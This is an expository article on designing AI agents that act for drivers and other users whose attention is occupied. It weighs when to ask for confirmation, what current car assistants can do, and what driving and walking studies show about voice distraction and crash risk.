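# AI agents for users whose attention is occupied: autonomy, confirmation and spoken reports

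## Handing a task to an assistant while busy with something else

An AI agent, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, carries out tasks of several steps with tools such as mail, a calendar, a payment account or a code editor. A delegated action is a step the agent takes in the user's name, such as sending a message or cancelling a booking. Drivers have used voice commands for years to play a song or call a number, but these commands have one step and an immediate result, so the driver hears if the wrong song starts. A delegated action can fail without anyone noticing at the time. The agent reads a booking, judges its terms and presses a button on a website, and the user may find the mistake hours later, after other people have acted on it.

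Delegation is most attractive when the user is busy with another task (the primary task), such as driving, walking through traffic, cooking or running a meeting. The assistant must not disturb the primary task, but this requirement is hard to meet when users ordinarily supervise software by looking at a screen and pressing a button.

### Eyes, hands and mind

A second task can distract a driver visually, manually or cognitively. Visual distraction means looking away from what the driver needs to see. Manual distraction means taking a hand off the controls. Cognitive distraction means thinking about something else, which can happen with both eyes on the road and both hands on the wheel. It comes from cognitive load, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Choosing a new time for a meeting takes up some of that capacity even if the driver does it entirely by voice.

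Typing a text message distracts the eyes, hands and mind at once. OKDIARIO's *There are four “underrated” Gemini commands in Android Auto* cites figures from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, which counts 3,208 people killed in crashes involving distracted drivers in 2024. The agency also warns that a driver who is texting may look away for five seconds, long enough for a car at 55 miles per hour to travel about 120 metres. These figures are a good reason to speak a message instead of typing it, but not to speak it instead of leaving it until later, because the death count combines all kinds of distraction and the five seconds cover only the time spent looking away from the road.

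That second comparison matters because a good voice assistant may add tasks to a drive as well as replace riskier ways of doing them. In Google's announcement *Gemini is here for Android Auto*, Kim (2025) invites drivers to turn the commute from "drive time" into "done time". AppleInsider's *Siri AI changed how I use my iPhone while driving* (2026) describes how a reviewer who had used the car's phone connection only for podcasts and navigation now uses the phone for more things on the road. One reviewer is weak evidence, but if many drivers do the same, the total load on them could rise even as each task becomes less distracting.

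### Cannot look, cannot think about it, not there

The phrase "hands-free" blurs some quite different situations.

A driver cannot look at a screen for more than a moment, but can listen and, on an empty motorway, can often think as well. A blind user cannot look at a screen either, but otherwise has little in common with the driver. A blind person sitting at a desk may have full attention to give the agent, can use a keyboard, and can have a list read out twice. The driver can read the screen after parking, but the blind user cannot read it later. Findings about one group therefore apply to the other only where the obstacle is being unable to look at the screen.

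At other times the user cannot think about what the assistant is saying. This lasts perhaps ten seconds for a driver merging into fast traffic and longer for a nurse measuring out a dose. Both can hear, and the nurse may even be able to see a display, so switching from screen to speech doesn't help. They may still answer, but a "yes" from a driver watching for a gap between two lorries may only mean that the driver wants the voice to stop.

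The user may also be unreachable, because the phone is on silent in a coat pocket or its owner is asleep. Neither speech nor a display will reach this person, so the agent has to leave a message that stays until they check it. An idle passenger's silence after hearing a proposal might pass for consent, but a merging driver's silence is ambiguous, and a sleeper's carries no information. An agent that treats a lack of objection as permission will therefore wrongly assume that sleeping users have consented.

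One person can go through all of this in half an hour by merging, cruising, parking and then leaving the phone in the car. Current products respond mostly to the driver's inability to look, which they infer from the car's motion. *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* (Kim, 2026) describes how video in Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's display, changes to audio when the driver sets off. *4 New CarPlay Features & Enhancements Coming With iOS 27* (SlashGear, 2026) describes the same behaviour in CarPlay, Apple's counterpart. Such a rule does not distinguish between driving in a traffic jam and driving through a motorway junction.

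Spoken navigation instructions provide a cruder way to pause the assistant at demanding moments. They take priority over conversation and tend to come just before a turn or an exit, when the driver needs to concentrate. In a hands-on test, however, a reviewer for Android Authority found that each instruction ended the conversation, so the driver had to restart it and work to get back to the subject. This is a nuisance when chatting about a holiday, but a driver cut off halfway through giving a command would be worse off, not knowing how much of it the assistant had registered.

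### What assistants can do in late 2026

Apple opened CarPlay to third-party chatbots in early 2026 with the iPhone update iOS 26.4. ChatGPT arrived in April and Anthropic's Claude by September; Engadget's *Which major chatbot apps work with CarPlay?* also lists Perplexity, Meta AI and Grok. CarPlay restricts these apps to voice for safety. A driver has to open the app first and cannot summon it with a wake word. The apps cannot control the car or anything inside other apps. They are chatbots in the sense given above, and the worst they can do directly is distract the driver or give a wrong answer.

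Google's Gemini app joined them on 11 November 2026. Daryanani (2026), in *Talk it through with Gemini, now on Apple CarPlay*, presents it as a way to brainstorm, catch up on the inbox and hear a daily briefing. Dnistran, in *Google’s Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay*, reports that with the user's permission it reads mail and calendar, and can work out when the driver needs to leave for the next appointment. The conversation then appears in the phone app, where the driver can review it after parking. Gemini therefore has access to more of the user's information than a plain chatbot, but none of the uses described by Dnistran or in Engadget's *Google brings the Gemini app to Apple CarPlay* (2026) changes anything outside the conversation. Drivers can also open Gemini through a button in Google Maps, where it can take some actions. Engadget's *How to use Gemini on Apple's CarPlay*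 (2026) describes asking it for directions, avoiding toll roads and reporting traffic incidents.

Gemini in Android Auto, which began rolling out in November 2025, can place calls and send text messages. In an example from Kim's 2025 announcement, a driver asks it to tell a friend about a traffic jam and include the arrival time, then changes the message without starting again. Google gives a similar example for cars that have its software built in: "Reply to Jane that I'm on my way and add my ETA." Since October 2026, Gemini in Android Auto has also been able to draw on the user's other Google apps, so "take me to my doctor's appointment" is enough to set a destination. According to Engadget's *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, this feature is optional and is not available in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria.

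In May 2026 Kim announced that drivers whose phones support it would also be able to order dinner by voice from the delivery service DoorDash "later this year". The driver asks for the usual tacos, Gemini prepares the order, and the driver confirms it with a tap. It is understandable that Google wants a deliberate act before money is spent, but the tap is also the only step for which the driver needs a hand and, presumably, a glance at the screen.

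Apple's own assistant can do more in CarPlay than third-party assistants can. Siri AI arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026. Before the release, SlashGear said it could perform multi-step tasks across apps. Auto Express' *Huge Apple CarPlay update revealed* gave two examples in which Siri AI finds what a partner wanted from the shop in the user's messages and sets a reminder, or looks up a friend's address and adds a stop to the route. After the release, SlashGear's *Your iPhone Might Be Missing Some Of iOS 27's Coolest New CarPlay* focused on finding things, such as an invitation or a recommended restaurant, and then getting directions. Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later and is not available in the European Union. Setting reminders and adding stops are delegated actions, but minor ones, since they affect only the driver.

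The more capable agents are still designed for a user at a screen. On some Android phones, Gemini can operate other apps by itself. ConsumerAffairs' *How Google’s Gemini can order dinner and book your ride* explains that it opens the delivery or taxi app in a separate virtual window and prepares the order. The user can follow along in the notifications, take over at any time, or wait and confirm the final step. Business Standard's *Google's November Pixel Drop* (2026) lists groceries, rides, food orders and finding restaurant reservations among the tasks, which Gemini can now also do in India, Japan and the UK. Programmers can similarly use a phone to direct agents that run on a computer. Anthropic added Remote Control to its coding agent Claude Code in February 2026, and OpenAI brought its coding agent Codex into the ChatGPT phone app in May. Both let someone direct the work away from the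 desk, but the phone may be in a pocket when the agent needs an answer.

Nearly all of this information comes from the makers' announcements and from journalists who summarised them or briefly tried a feature. These sources show which functions exist or are on their way, but not how often they work. In *Chat with Gemini in your car*, a help page for Android Auto, Google warns that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact and that users should not rely on it for critical information or safety-related matters while driving.

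### One sentence from a driver

Suppose a driver stuck behind an accident says, "Tell Dana I'll be late, move my three o'clock, and cancel the hotel if it's free." The request takes about five seconds to say and delegates three actions. These differ in reversibility (how fully, how cheaply and until when someone can undo them), in who else they affect, and in what the agent must find out before acting.

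| Request | Can the driver undo it? | Who else is affected? | What must the agent find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Dana I'll be late | Not once Dana has read it; a correction can follow | Dana | Which Dana, late for what, and by how much |
| Move my three o'clock | The calendar entry, easily; the notices to others, no | Everyone invited | A new time |
| Cancel the hotel if it's free | Only by booking again, if a room is left, perhaps at a higher price | Anyone sharing the booking | Which booking, whether cancelling costs anything, and until when |

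Sending the message to Dana is close to what Gemini already does in Android Auto. The message cannot be taken back, but it is the least worrying of the three tasks because a wrong arrival time wastes a few minutes of Dana's time and a second message can correct it. The assistant can also find most of the missing detail without asking, since the navigation app has the estimated arrival time. The name is the exception, because if the driver knows two people called Dana, one of them a client, sending the message to the wrong one would cause embarrassment that a correction could not fully undo.

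The driver has not given a new time for the meeting, so the agent has to pick one or ask. Moving the meeting is harmless on a private calendar, but if six colleagues are invited, a bad guess means sending six notices, then six more to correct it. The agent could instead write to the colleagues and propose a time, which is more polite but keeps the task open for hours, probably beyond the end of the drive.

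The hotel request is the hard one because the driver wants the room cancelled only if cancellation is free, and leaves the agent to judge whether it is. In an example from Kim's 2025 announcement, a driver asks Gemini to find the address of that night's hotel in an email and navigate there. An agent cancelling the room may have to read the same email. If it misreads the address, the driver takes a wrong turn and notices, but misreading the cancellation terms could leave the driver paying for an unused room. If the agent cancels the wrong booking, the driver could arrive at midnight with nowhere to sleep. The request also doesn't cover small fees. If cancelling costs five euros, an agent that takes "free" literally would keep the room, though many drivers would rather pay the fee.

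Waiting is not always safe either. If the driver can cancel a room for free until six o'clock but doesn't park until half past six, an agent that saves its question for the end of the journey has in effect decided to keep the room.

### What a question costs

An agent that took no chances would ask which Dana the driver meant, read the message back, ask permission to send it, offer times for the meeting, ask whether to notify the others, name the hotel, state the terms and ask for final confirmation. After making a one-sentence request, the driver would have to deal with eight prompts at 110 kilometres per hour. If the agent asked nothing, it would not interrupt the driver, but it would have to guess several times, including once when spending somebody's money.

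A rough way to set the two costs against each other is to say that a question is worth asking when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the planned action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *q* the chance that the user, when asked, notices the error and stops it (the catch rate), and *c* the cost of the question in attention. Take some invented numbers. If the agent misreads cancellation terms one time in fifty, a lost night costs 200 euros, and the driver would catch half of such errors, the question saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 euros on average. For the message to Dana, with the same error rates and a loss of perhaps 5 euros' worth of annoyance, it saves five cents. An agent that asks only one question should ask about the hotel.

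The term *c* is hard to fit into this calculation. Part of it is irritation, which could be given a monetary value. The rest is a small increase in the risk of a crash, which other people on the road share even though they have no stake in the hotel. *c* also varies from one minute to the next. Two euros may well justify a short question on an empty road, but *c* is far higher during a merge. The question is probably also less useful then, since *q* is likely to fall when the driver has no attention left for the answer.

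## What driving and walking studies measure about divided attention

The attention a question takes, *c* in the inequality above, has no natural unit. Researchers measure it indirectly by timing drivers' reactions, tracking their eyes, asking them how hard a task felt, or counting crashes. Reaction times and drivers' own ratings indicate that talking to a machine takes a fair amount of attention. Crash records mostly show no extra danger from talking on a phone, and some show less danger than in ordinary driving. Designers of voice assistants for cars have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

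### Signals, sums and glances

The detection response task, an international standard (ISO 17488), measures cognitive load by how quickly and reliably a driver responds to a signal. Every three to five seconds, a red light comes on at the edge of the driver's view, and the driver presses a switch attached to a finger or thumb as quickly as possible. In some experiments, such as those in *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands*, a small vibration can replace the light. A press more than 2.5 seconds after the signal counts as a miss. Researchers compare the driver's reaction times and misses with those from driving alone.

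In this task, drivers press a switch when a light comes on. A driver whose mind is elsewhere responds late or not at all, so the task detects a kind of distraction that cameras don't detect. But pressing a switch is very different from braking for a child, and the test adds a task of its own, so a driver who talks to the car during it is driving, talking and responding to the light at once.

Slower reactions mean little without a comparison, so many studies include the operation-span task to mark the top of the scale. People don't do this task in ordinary driving, but it is about as hard as a purely mental task can reasonably get in a moving car. The driver alternates between judging whether an equation is correct and hearing a word to remember, then recalls all the words in order after two to five of them. For example, the driver might hear "three divided by one, minus one, is two" (true),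 "cat", "two times two, plus one, is four" (false) and "box", and then have to recall "cat" and "box".

Drivers also rate their own workload, usually on the NASA Task Load Index. Its six questions cover mental demand, physical demand, hurry, success, effort and frustration, each rated on a 21-point scale.

Studies usually measure visual distraction by the length of each glance away from the road and the total time the eyes spend off the road during a task. NHTSA (2013) recommends that a task require glances of at most 2 seconds each and 12 seconds in total. The car industry's 2006 guidelines set the same limit for a single glance but allow 20 seconds in total (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026, *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*). In a study that the U.S. Department of Transportation summarised, texting took drivers' eyes off the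 road for an average of 23.3 seconds, which exceeds both totals.

NHTSA chose to measure glances because earlier research had linked them to crashes, while no such link had been established for lane-keeping or other measures of driving performance. Its voluntary guidelines cover built-in equipment that the driver operates by hand and eye, but not voice tasks. NHTSA planned separate guidelines for voice, but according to Monk and colleagues it has yet to publish any. Carmakers therefore have a limit for how long a driver may look at a screen, but not for how much mental effort a voice task may require. The 12-second limit on total glance time is also poorly suited to speech, because a driver who talks with an assistant for several minutes can exceed it with brief, widely spaced glances.

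Two of NHTSA's general principles make sense for an agent that talks. The driver should be able to stop any task at any time, and the driver, not the device, should set the pace.

### What talking to a car does to attention

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile*, set out to put everyday distractions on a single scale. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity that lives on donations from motoring clubs, their members and insurers, sponsored the work at the University of Utah. Volunteers did the same tasks without driving, in a simulator, and in a real car on residential streets. For each task the researchers combined reaction times, self-ratings and other measures into a score *x*, then stretched the scores so that driving alone came out at 1 and the operation-span task at 5:

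rating = 1 + 4 × (*x* − *x* for driving alone) / (*x* for operation span − *x* for driving alone)

A rating of 3 therefore means a load halfway between that of simply driving and that of memorising words between sums. The scale does not measure risk, so a task that adds twice as much load may not add twice as much danger.

| Task while driving | Rating |
|---|---|
| Listening to the radio | 1.21 |
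| Listening to an audiobook | 1.75 |
| Talking on a hands-free phone | 2.27 |
| Talking with a passenger | 2.33 |
| Talking on a hand-held phone | 2.45 |
| Using a speech-to-text system for messages | 3.06 |

Holding the phone made little difference to mental load. The message system made no recognition errors, because an experimenter was secretly typing what the driver said, but it still caused the highest mental load. Better speech recognition alone will therefore not make dictating a message as undemanding as listening to the radio.

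The group followed this up in 2014 by separating listening from replying. Drivers who only listened to messages had about the same load as drivers on the phone, roughly category 2, and composing a reply raised it to category 3. Load did not differ systematically between messages read by a human voice and those read by a synthetic one. The researchers also tested the Siri of the time for sending texts, posting to social media and changing calendar appointments. Load rose above category 4 even though the drivers neither looked at the phone nor touched it, and two of them crashed in the simulator. In *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2016) attributed this largely to errors. Siri gave different responses to what seemed to be the same command, often required exact wording, and made the driver start again when a dictation went wrong.

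The 2016 paper itself reports a much larger experiment, with 257 drivers aged 21 to 70 and ten car models from 2015. On the first day each driver drove a 2.7-mile suburban loop three times, once with no other task, once while doing the operation-span task, and once while giving the car voice commands to call a contact, dial a number or tune the radio. The drivers then took the car home for five days to practise and came back to repeat the test.

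Voice commands averaged 3.34 on the scale, ranging from 2.37 in a Chevy Equinox to 4.57 in a Mazda 6. Systems that drivers found intuitive and that finished the job quickly produced less load. Practice helped, but after five days drivers still reacted 41.8 per cent more slowly to the light during voice commands than when only driving. Older drivers reacted 18.2 per cent more slowly than the youngest group when only driving and 29.7 per cent more slowly when talking to the car. Many drivers also glanced at the dashboard display during tasks that did not require them to look at anything.

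The best-known result concerns the time after a command. The researchers sorted the light signals into three-second bins, counting from the moment the last voice task ended, and found that average reaction time in milliseconds closely followed the curve

RT(*n*) = 806 × *n*^(−0.188)

where *n* is the number of the bin. This works out at about 806 milliseconds in the first three seconds, 655 in the third bin and 533 in the ninth, which ends at 27 seconds. Until then, reactions were still measurably slower than in driving alone. At 25 miles per hour a car covers about 300 metres in that time. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Hands Free Phase III Research Fact Sheet* (2015) gives the same 27 seconds.

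The number marks the last bin in which the difference was statistically significant, but with 257 drivers even a small difference can be significant. The researchers estimated that the load had dropped from the level of the operation-span task at 3 seconds to roughly that of a phone call at 15 seconds. Still, a driver who finishes an exchange just before a junction has not fully regained attention by the time they reach it. Strayer and colleagues point out that the same is true of a driver who deals with a message at a red light and is still recovering when the light turns green.

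The rating for the old Siri is a poor guide to an assistant of 2026, since a driver can now change a dictated message without starting again. The 3.06 rating for flawless dictation is a better guide. In the 2026 road test of Google's Gemini Live, discussed in the next section, Monk and colleagues measured a load similar to that of a hands-free call.

The Utah tasks were also simpler than delegating to an agent. Dialling a number has one right outcome, but to move a meeting, a user has to recall the rest of the week and choose a new time. In 2004, Patten and colleagues compared simple and complex phone conversations among drivers on a motorway. In the simple conversation, drivers recalled a single digit. In the complex one, they remembered numbers and did mental arithmetic, and they reacted 45 per cent more slowly than with no conversation. Sorting out a hotel's cancellation terms is probably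 between the two in difficulty.

In 2008 Caird and colleagues pooled 33 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effects of cell phones on driver performance* and found that phone tasks slowed reactions by a quarter of a second on average, with similar delays for hands-free and hand-held phones. At 110 kilometres per hour a car travels nearly eight metres in that time. Their 2018 update, which Monk and colleagues summarise, again showed slower reactions to hazards and more missed targets at the edge of vision. Talking with a passenger had much the same effect as talking on the phone. Mental load has no consistent effect on steering. In some experiments drivers kept to their lane better while distracted, perhaps because steering on an easy road is so automatic that thinking about it does not help.

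### What the crash records show

Slower reactions ought to lead to more crashes. To find out whether they do, researchers have put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars and recorded their normal driving. These naturalistic studies compare the seconds before a crash or near-crash with stretches of uneventful driving, usually by means of an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (crashes with the task / crashes without it) ÷ (uneventful clips with the task / uneventful clips without it)

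A value above 1 means the task is more common before crashes than at other times, and a value below 1 means it is less common.

Victor and colleagues applied this method to rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large US research programme. In the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014), they report an odds ratio of 5.6 for texting and 0.1 for talking or listening on a phone, the latter a tenfold reduction in risk. None of the drivers in their sample crashed while on a call.

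This result was extreme, but it was in the same direction as earlier ones. Carsten and Merat (2015), in *Protective or Not?*, presented it alongside studies of lorries by Olson and colleagues (2009), of lorries and buses by Hickman and colleagues (2010), and of cars by Fitch and colleagues (2013). A dagger marks the statistically significant values.

| Study | Vehicles | Texting | Talking, hand-held | Talking, hands-free |
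|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Lorries | 23.24† | 1.04 | 0.44† |
| Hickman and colleagues | Lorries and buses | no figure | 0.89 | 0.65† |
| Fitch and colleagues | Cars | 1.73† | 0.99 | 0.73 and 0.71 (two types of hands-free phone) |
| Victor and colleagues | Cars | 5.6† | 0.1† (both kinds of phone together) | 0.1† (both kinds of phone together) |

The estimates for texting vary greatly, but all are above 1. None of the estimates for talking is clearly above 1. In *The impact of hand held and hands free cell phone use* (2013), Fitch and colleagues report that people with hands-free phones often picked up or handled a phone anyway.

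Victor's team also found that drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close, and looked back too late to stop. Most of these glances lasted less than two seconds, so NHTSA's limit makes such bad timing less likely but does not guarantee that a glance is safe. A confirmation that requires one tap on a screen may meet every guideline and still draw the driver's eyes down at the wrong moment.

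Later analyses disagree about whether talking on a phone raises the risk of a crash. Dingus and colleagues reported in 2016 that hand-held conversation more than doubled the odds of a crash (odds ratio 2.2). Young (2017), in *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving*, reanalysed the SHRP 2 data and objected that many of the drivers on the phone were also doing something else, while the comparison group was only driving. After he corrected for this and removed all records in which the driver had made an error, his estimate was below 1. Pooling it with earlier studies produced an estimate of 0.72.

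His correction for extra tasks is reasonable. Removing the driver errors is harder to defend, since they include running stop signs and failing to yield. If a conversation makes someone miss a stop sign and crash, removing that record excludes a case of the harm under investigation.

The results also depend on which crashes are counted. *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction*, from the US insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), reports that talking on a phone did significantly raise the odds of a crash once the researchers excluded incidents in which a tyre merely struck something, such as a kerb. These figures were rough and were not adjusted for the kind of driver or the conditions.

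Dingus and colleagues (2019) studied 3,454 drivers in *The prevalence of and crash risk associated with primarily cognitive secondary tasks*. As a group, mental tasks such as talking carried significantly higher crash odds than alert, attentive and sober driving, but no higher odds than driving in general, which includes drivers who are texting, tired or drunk. Most of these tasks were conversations with passengers. Hands-free phone calls on their own did not have raised odds, which is about the most favorable finding in this literature for voice assistants.

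### Why experiments and crash records disagree

Monk and colleagues suggest that drivers in conversation compensate for their slower reactions by leaving a longer gap, slowing down or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult. Experiments support this only in part. Caird and colleagues found no appreciable drop in speed or increase in following distance in their 2008 analysis. In a simulator study that Carsten and Merat review, drivers doing subtraction in their heads kept a longer gap when following another car but tended to pull in closer when overtaking.

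Drivers may also put off calls until the road is quiet, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides when the task starts. Victor's team compared crashes with closely matched stretches of driving, which should have removed some of the effect of timing, and talking still looked safer than not talking. Carsten and Merat accept that good timing could make real calls less risky than simulated ones but don't believe it could cut the risk tenfold. To the extent that timing explains the crash figures, they are weak evidence that an assistant can safely start conversations itself, because the driver hasn't chosen the moment.

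A call could also keep a tired driver awake. This would fit the results for lorry drivers on long journeys, but it fits Victor's sample badly because few drivers in it were drowsy.

Victor and colleagues prefer an explanation based on where drivers look. A driver on a call is less likely to be texting. In their recordings, drivers on the phone looked away from the road ahead about as much as other drivers did, but mostly at the mirrors and the sides of the windscreen, and almost never at another task. Drivers use such glances to follow the traffic, and they may still notice the car in front getting larger while looking there. Carsten and Merat think this effect is rather small. If it is real, talking is safe mainly in comparison with what drivers would otherwise be doing, which agrees with the 2019 results.

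The most convincing explanation, however, is that the two kinds of study cover different dangers. Victor's team examined only rear-end events. Naturalistic studies generally record with forward-facing radar and cameras, which capture a sudden approach to the car in front well but hazards from the side poorly. People react almost by instinct to an object looming in front of them, and mental load can even help because it tends to fix a driver's gaze on the road ahead.

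Conversation uses up the judgement that drivers need at junctions and crossings. Harbluk and colleagues (2007) had 21 drivers do sums over a hands-free phone while driving through a Canadian city. With harder sums, the drivers checked traffic lights less often and braked hard more often, and two of them stopped looking at their mirrors and instruments altogether. Anttila and Luoma (2005) had drivers do a memory task on real streets. At one zebra crossing, the share of encounters with pedestrians that went wrong rose from 25 to 53 per cent. At another, the share did not rise, but the problems were more serious. Carsten and Merat note that in Great Britain in 2013, 61 per cent of injury accidents happened at junctions, and 21 per cent of fatal accidents were collisions between a vehicle and a pedestrian.

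Serious crashes are also too rare for naturalistic studies to provide much evidence about them, and even estimates for milder events are imprecise. Fitch (2014) estimated that milder events occurred at 0.61 times the normal rate during calls on a car's built-in phone system, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 1.41. Such calls might therefore prevent most of these events or make them 41 per cent more frequent.

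Studies that start from serious crashes have the opposite problem. McEvoy and colleagues (2005) studied drivers who had gone to hospital after a crash in Perth, Australia, and compared their phone use before the crash with that on matched trips the week before. They found that using a phone made a crash about four times as likely, and that hands-free phones (3.8 times) were little better than hand-held ones (4.9 times). That estimate is still in dispute. Young objected that some drivers may not have been on the road for the whole comparison period, and calculated that the true figure might be as low as 1.1. One of the Perth researchers and a colleague replied that the study had already allowed for faulty memories and that Young's method could not test for them.

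Video also can't show how demanding a driver's conversation is. In SHRP 2, coders noted tasks only from five seconds before the critical moment to one second after it. A driver who finished a difficult voice exchange ten seconds before that moment would count as undistracted, even though the Utah measurements suggest that this driver would still be slow to react. The same error occurs in the uneventful clips, so it tends to pull the odds ratio towards 1. This could hide a moderate risk but is unlikely to make a risk look like a benefit.

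Experiments and crash records both show that looking at a phone and handling it are dangerous. Ordinary hands-free talk is very unlikely to be as dangerous as texting, but the evidence that it is harmless is weaker, because it comes mainly from mild events in front of the car. Monk and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, write that only visual and manual distraction raises crash risk, which is a stronger claim than these studies support. None of the studies covered people delegating tasks to an agent. That may differ from a phone call with a friend, who rarely needs a decision by a deadline and can usually wait when the driver stops talking to deal with traffic.

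### Attention on foot

Pedestrians can stop moving, unlike drivers in traffic. They also look at their phones far more freely, so studies of walking show how competing demands from the surroundings affect the phone task itself.

*Interaction in 4-Second Bursts* (Oulasvirta et al., 2005) reports a study of people searching the web on a mobile phone in a range of everyday urban situations. In the laboratory, participants could keep their attention on the phone for more than 16 seconds at a time. In the most demanding situations, they could do so for only a few seconds before looking up to see where they were going. Phones and web pages are much faster now, but people still have to look up as they walk. If an agent shows a paragraph of cancellation terms to someone who is walking, that person will probably read it in pieces and may press the confirm button before reaching the end.

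Talking on the phone also changes what walkers notice. Hyman and colleagues sent a clown on a unicycle across a university square and then asked passers-by whether they had seen him (*Did you see the unicycling clown?*, 2010). Only about a quarter of those talking on a phone had noticed him, compared with about half of those walking alone without a device. The result matches a 2007 driving experiment by Strayer and Drews, in which drivers on a hands-free phone later recognised fewer than half as many of the objects they had passed, even when they had looked at them for just as long.

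In 2012, Schwebel and colleagues had 138 students cross a simulated street while talking on the phone, texting, listening to music or doing nothing else. Virtual cars hit the texters and the music listeners more often than the undistracted students. Phone conversation had no such clear effect. Music had a worse effect than talking, even though the radio distracts drivers little on the Utah scale, probably because pedestrians listen for traffic and headphones mask the sound. A spoken report played through a walker's headphones could also mask traffic, even if the report is easy to follow.

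A message can take up people's attention even if they don't answer it. In *The attentional cost of receiving a cell phone notification* (2015), Stothart and colleagues gave students a monotonous computer task in which they had to respond quickly to most items and hold back on a few. The researchers secretly called or texted some of the students during the task. Even without picking up their phones, those students made more errors than students who received nothing. The effect was similar in size to what other experiments had found for people using a phone. The researchers think a buzz makes people wonder who is contacting them and what they want.

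These students were sitting at a desk, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a car or on a street. The mechanism should still apply to an agent's messages, perhaps more strongly, since a driver who has just asked for a hotel cancellation has good reason to suspect that the buzz is about money. A buzz distracts users even when they ignore it, but the agent can avoid this by leaving its question silently on the phone for the user to find later.

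## Speech compared with screens

A silent question on the phone doesn't distract the driver, but a question about a room that is free to cancel until six o'clock may need an answer before the driver parks. The agent then has to use speech or a screen. In a moving car, speech is usually better, although it suits only some of what an agent needs to convey.

### Separate senses, shared thinking

People can follow a radio play while ironing but not while reading a letter, even an easy letter. In the 1980s the American psychologist Christopher Wickens explained such differences with multiple resource theory, which holds that people have several partly separate supplies of attention. Two tasks interfere more when they need more of the same supplies, so interference doesn't depend only on the tasks' total difficulty. Seeing and hearing draw on different supplies, and so do spatial material (positions,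 distances, movements) and verbal material (words and numbers). Acting uses supplies partly separate from those for perceiving and thinking, and acting with the hands uses supplies partly separate from those for speaking.

| Activity | Sense | Material | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering through traffic | Eyes | Mostly spatial | Hands and feet |
| Reading a message and tapping a reply | Eyes | Verbal | Hands |
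| Hearing a message and answering aloud | Ears | Verbal | Voice |

Wickens later also divided vision into focal vision, which picks out detail, as in reading, and ambient vision, which registers movement and the position of the body. Staying in lane relies largely on ambient vision, so a driver reading a phone may stay in lane for a few seconds and still fail to see brake lights.

In a version of the theory from 2002, the interference between two tasks has two parts:

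interference = combined demand of the tasks + conflict over shared resources

Reading a message aloud instead of displaying it reduces the conflict but does little to reduce the demand, because deciding whether to pay a five-euro cancellation fee takes the same thought whether the driver hears or reads about it. *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) cites the theory in favour of voice in cars, but also cites a finding by Recarte and Nunes (2000) that attending to words and remembering them can interfere with the visual processing that driving requires.

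Some spoken questions should also interfere with driving more than others. An agent that asks which of two hotels is closer to the ring road makes the driver picture a map, which uses the spatial resources that steering needs. Answering is also harder than listening, and Monk and colleagues cite experiments in which producing speech interfered with driving more than understanding it did.

### What a listener cannot do

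Speech arrives one word at a time. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, a message of 100 words takes

100 ÷ 150 × 60 = 40 seconds

to hear. A car at 110 kilometres per hour travels 1.2 kilometres in that time. Someone at a desk, reading silently at perhaps 240 words a minute, would need 25 seconds for the whole message but rarely has to read all of it. A reader who wants the deadline for cancelling a hotel can look for the digits. A listener has to wait for the voice to get there, which may take the full 40 seconds.

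Faster playback helps people who have practised listening to it. Many blind people, for example, set their screen readers, which read a display aloud, well above normal speaking rate. A driver who hears from an agent twice a week has not had that practice and must also watch the road.

A listener can't look back at spoken words, so a driver who was checking a mirror when the agent said "non-refundable" may hear only the price. Lists are especially awkward. If the agent reads out four hotels, the driver has to remember the first while listening to the fourth and judging all of them. This closely resembles the operation-span task, in which people have to remember words while doing sums in between.

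Everyone else in the car can hear the conversation between the driver and the agent. A client in the passenger seat may learn what the driver is paying for a hotel, or that the driver is moving another client's meeting. Noise in the car can also make it harder for the agent to understand the driver. Engadget advises people whose chatbot misunderstands them to close the car windows, since road noise and poor microphones both interfere with recognition.

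Speech also requires the user and the assistant to take turns. In the road test by Monk and colleagues, some participants talked over the assistant, which began a new response before it had finished the previous one. Patchy mobile coverage interrupted other exchanges, and the experimenter had to reset the system. Users can see when a page has only partly loaded, but when a voice stops, they may not know whether it has finished or been cut off.

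A screen avoids most of these problems, but a driver can safely read very little on it. At 240 words a minute, a driver can read eight words in a two-second glance and 48 in the 12 seconds that NHTSA allows for a whole task. These figures are optimistic, because the eyes also need time to find the text and focus on it.

### Gemini Live on the road

In January 2026 Monk and colleagues published a test of Gemini Live, the conversational mode of Google's assistant, on public roads around Bowie, Maryland. The participants drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer for a little over an hour on a route without highways, with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. They wore eye-tracking glasses and did the detection response task, in which the signal was a vibration at the collarbone.

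The researchers recruited 32 people to reach a target of 24, with equal numbers of men and women in four age groups from 18 to 60. They excluded six for reasons including driving ability and equipment failure, although the abstract gives 32 as the number who completed the tasks. All participants had to use voice assistants regularly, and all practised every task on the road before the test.

Each driver did five things: followed a muted navigation display, talked on a hands-free phone, asked Gemini a single question, had a longer conversation with it, and did the operation-span task. The navigation display stayed on throughout and served as the baseline. Drivers could choose their own topics or take one from the experimenter.

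| Task | Vibrations missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation display only | 29% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Gemini, single question | 45% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Gemini, longer conversation | 43% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
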